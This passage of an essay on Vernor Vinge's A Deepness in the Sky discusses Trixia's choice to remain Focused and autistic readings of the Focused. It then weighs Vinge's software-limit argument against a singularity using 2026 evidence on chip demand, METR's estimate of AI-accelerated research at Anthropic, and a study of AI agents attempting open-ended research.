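After the revolt, Reynolt, now free herself, begins releasing the others. Ezr has waited decades for Trixia. She greets him eagerly and can talk about her feelings again, but says she wants to stay with the Spiders and keep translating. Ezr accuses Pham of lying about her recovery, but Trixia has stopped the treatment partway. Reynolt explains that going further would destroy knowledge Trixia has gained, and probably the gift for languages she was born with. Pham tells Ezr that if people can live on their own and clearly express their wishes, "you have to listen". Ezr wonders whether this is simply one of life's tragedies.

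Trixia's choice gives Muir some support, because she knows what Focus is and wants to keep part of it. But she decides with a mind that Focus has already changed. Nickerson thought the earlier Trixia, who was disturbed even by the Emergents' paintings, would have been horrified. Pham's rule depends only on whether the person who exists now can speak for herself, so nobody has to decide which Trixia is the real one. By that standard she is entitled to refuse more treatment, and the Emergents still had no right to Focus her.

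Hoffmann, an autistic writer, thinks Trixia chose well but objects to much of the novel before that choice. The Focused are blunt and literal, miss sarcasm and avoid eye contact, although none of this follows from being absorbed in one subject. Other characters, including the sympathetic ones, call them zombies or machine parts, even though they plainly think and feel. Hoffmann thinks the resemblance to autism is deliberate. One Emergent compares the Focused to fixated artists and says that "a little of Focus has always been part of the human race".

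Hoffmann also points to Underhill's son Brent, a quiet Spider who is fascinated by knots and takes social rules literally. When kidnappers seize the Underhill children, Brent fights back better than any of the others. Vinge could evidently write an autistic character well. Hoffmann concludes that Vinge was using Focus as a metaphor for ordinary people's tunnel vision, since Pham tells Ezr that his years of obsession with rescuing Trixia were a kind of Focus too. To make the metaphor vivid, Vinge gave exaggerated autistic traits to people whom the other characters see as less than human.

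Other readers take the ending as a defence of neurodiversity, in which Trixia claims the right to a mind that works differently from most. Hoffmann would agree with much of that, so the dispute is over whether one scene can make up for hundreds of pages in which characters call the Focused "zipheads". The scene partly does, because Pham, who once wanted to use the Focused as tools, insists on Trixia's right to decide. But Ezr, who loves her, still sees her choice as a loss, and Vinge leaves him with that view.

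## Could a singularity fail to happen for the reasons the book gives?

Vinge gave very different weight to the novel's two reasons for the missing AI. He never offered the Zones as a claim about the real galaxy. In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, an interview from around the time *The Children of the Sky* came out, he said they rest on an essentially magical assumption. They make the singularity a place people could travel to instead of a time they wait for. He added, "I think in reality we're all in the Slow Zone." He probably meant that the real galaxy has no Beyond to escape to. He can hardly have meant that superhuman AI is impossible, since the headline quotes him as expecting the singularity to be "very obvious" when it happens.

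The characters can't tell whether physics rules out AI or engineers just keep failing to build it, because a failed project would have identifiable engineering faults in either case. More failures don't help, because both explanations predict them. To tell the difference, someone would have to take the same design to the Beyond and see it work. The characters' own brains would also mislead them, because human-level minds made of ordinary matter suggest that an equally clever machine ought to be possible.

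If AI research on Earth had made no progress, people here would be in the same position. Success is easier to interpret than failure, because one machine that can do a job proves machines can do it. This makes it possible to check the software explanation against what has happened since Vinge proposed it.

### From weak hardware to unmanageable software

Vinge's early doubts were mostly about hardware. In his 1993 essay, under the heading "Can the Singularity be Avoided?", he tried to imagine the symptoms people would see if the singularity was not coming. He described a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. The participants generally agreed that minds could exist without biology but disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. The majority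 expected machines to catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak.

Vinge wrote that the singularity might never happen if that last group was right, or if the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle, two well-known critics of machine intelligence, was right. In that case, hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complicated design work. They would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge expected people to see this as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress.

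By the time of the 1999 Salon interview, Vinge had come to see software as the main obstacle to a singularity. But he didn't rule out overcoming it, and he saw some hope in the internet, which let thousands of programmers work together on open-source projects. He agreed that this might be making people collectively more intelligent.

### Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law

In the scenario "Legacy Software Forever" from his 2005 talk, Vinge expressed the difficulty as a mock law that the effectiveness of software is proportional to the logarithm of the power of the hardware. He called it "Murphy's counterpoint" to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

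Suppose hardware improves from 10³ units to 10⁹, a millionfold increase. The base-ten logarithm goes from 3 to 9, so the software becomes only three times as effective. Tripling its effectiveness again would require hardware of 10²⁷ units, a further improvement of a billion billion times.

The formula is partly a joke, and the tripling depends on the choice of units. If each unit were a hundred times larger, the same improvement would run from 10 to 10⁷, and the software would become seven times as effective.

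The counterpoint alone wouldn't stop progress. As long as hardware keeps doubling at regular intervals, its logarithm rises steadily, and so does the quality of software. But each equal step in software requires ten times as much computing power as the one before, and somebody has to be willing to pay for it.

### The Age of Failed Dreams

In his 2007 talk, Vinge described what might happen if customers stopped paying. He called the early years of this future the "Age of Failed Dreams", and it would arrive in stages:

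1. Large software projects that try to use the growing power of hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until the only option is to walk away.
2. Demand for more advanced hardware falls, because nobody can make proper use of it.
3. Manufacturers slow their schedules, and Moore's Law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight.
4. Basic research in materials science stagnates, partly because scientists no longer get new generations of computers.
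5. Strong AI never arrives, and neither do other technologies that would depend on something like it, such as machines that can assemble almost anything from molecules.

Vinge illustrated the first stage with air traffic control. Human controllers occasionally cause two aircraft to collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point at once. According to the Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, Vinge said enormous software projects had already failed at the FBI and the US tax service.

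Data storage would be among the last kinds of hardware to stop improving, because its structure is simple and regular. People would end up with wonderful entertainment and some very large databases, but without the software to exploit them. Vinge pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes, asking where the singularity was.

In the 1993 essay, engineers get stuck because they can't automate chip design, whereas in the 2007 talk their customers lose interest. The later version is easier to believe because it requires only a long run of expensive disappointments, not a deep limit to what machines can do. But it is also easier to interrupt, since a profitable new use for fast chips would stop the process at the second stage.

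Vinge didn't expect any of this to happen, since he still thought a singularity was more likely, barring catastrophe. But in 2005 he warned his audience not to trust a single grand projection, and advised them to work out several scenarios and watch for the symptoms of each.

### Where the chain broke

As of late 2026, most symptoms of the Age of Failed Dreams are absent. Big software projects had failed before Vinge's 2007 talk, but buyers of advanced hardware did not give up. Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). About 93 per cent of it came from data centres. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with a world where programmers can only dig up old code or rewrite what already exists.

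Vinge had described the way out in the same 2005 talk, in the scenario where the singularity does happen. He expected some of the most desirable software to be very large and impossible to specify properly, even though customers were sure they would recognise success when they saw it. He called projects of this kind "Mongo Projects". To build them, he looked to methods modelled on biology, including neural networks. Researchers had been trying such methods for a long time, and he thought the hardware might finally be good enough. Programming could then become "training/teaching".

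That is roughly how today's most capable systems came about. Engineers write a program that trains a neural network, and the training adjusts billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Nobody has to choose those numbers or work out what each one is for, so the difficulty of writing and organising code by hand, though real, didn't prevent capable AI.

Training did not make software easier to understand either. Vinge expected trained programs to waste far more computing power than even the most wasteful programmers of 2005 did, and he thought it would be harder to see where the waste came from. He also asked whether anyone should trust such programs with people's lives. In the novel, Sura runs a starship on code that no one fully understands. AI companies don't fully understand their models either, but this has not stopped them from building better ones.

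### Can AI do research that nobody can easily check?

A stronger reason for doubt in 2026 is that AI does much better on some kinds of work than on others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In the usual account of a runaway singularity, AI takes over AI research. Part of that research is improving a score, but it also involves open-ended decisions about which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an approach.

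In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could do this part too. They took the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An AI agent had six days to answer each question and write its own paper. It could use the web, $3,000 of access to AI models, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

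The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers kept finding the papers inadequate, and the agents kept adding caveats instead of changing direction. They finished with more than half the money unspent.

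Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. But a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of the failures, so they weren't peculiar to one model.

These results are almost the reverse of the novel, where Pham knows what he wants from the fleet's software but couldn't write it in a lifetime, even with a thousand friends. The agents could write the software but were poor judges of what was worth doing with it. They were closer to readers' idea of the novel's Focused researchers, who work tirelessly and are hard to turn from a wrong track.

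The gap could last for some time because open-ended work takes experts a long time to grade. A computer can check many programming tasks automatically, whereas Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took experts days. Training AI on such judgements would require the same expert time. This barrier doesn't look permanent, though, because people can still recognise good research when they see it, as Vinge expected of the customers for his Mongo Projects, and better methods might need fewer of their judgements. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They mainly argue that people and organisations will take longer to change.

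### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Another reason for doubt is that Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate.

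A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The October report is better evidence about the period it covers because it rests on measurements, but the interview may reflect later developments.

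Steady progress would also be a weak argument against a singularity. Vinge expected the change to be sudden, but he defined the singularity by what the new minds could do. Steady progress could still produce minds that capable, though it would take longer.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

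The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two explanations METR gave for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's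 early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR's findings are some evidence against Murphy's counterpoint. If software improved only with the logarithm of hardware, a company whose hardware had been growing tenfold each year would need it to grow a hundredfold each year to double the pace of improvement. But METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. A score on a set of benchmarks isn't quite what Vinge meant by effectiveness, but something besides hardware is evidently making the models better.

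The findings don't contradict the doubts about open-ended work, since much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, has a similar limitation. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently beginning with the reasoning models of 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

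AI can speed up research considerably without being able to do all of it. By Brooks's arithmetic, a researcher who spends half their time on engineering would only double their pace if the engineering became instant. Any further gain has to come from the other half, which includes the judgement that the agents lacked. This limit disappears if AI acquires that judgement.

If AI remains good mainly at checkable tasks, that alone wouldn't produce the world of the novel, where hardware stopped improving long ago. Customers would also have to decide that it isn't worth what they are spending on chips. Vinge's chain could then begin at its second stage, with buyers who can't make enough use of the hardware they already have.
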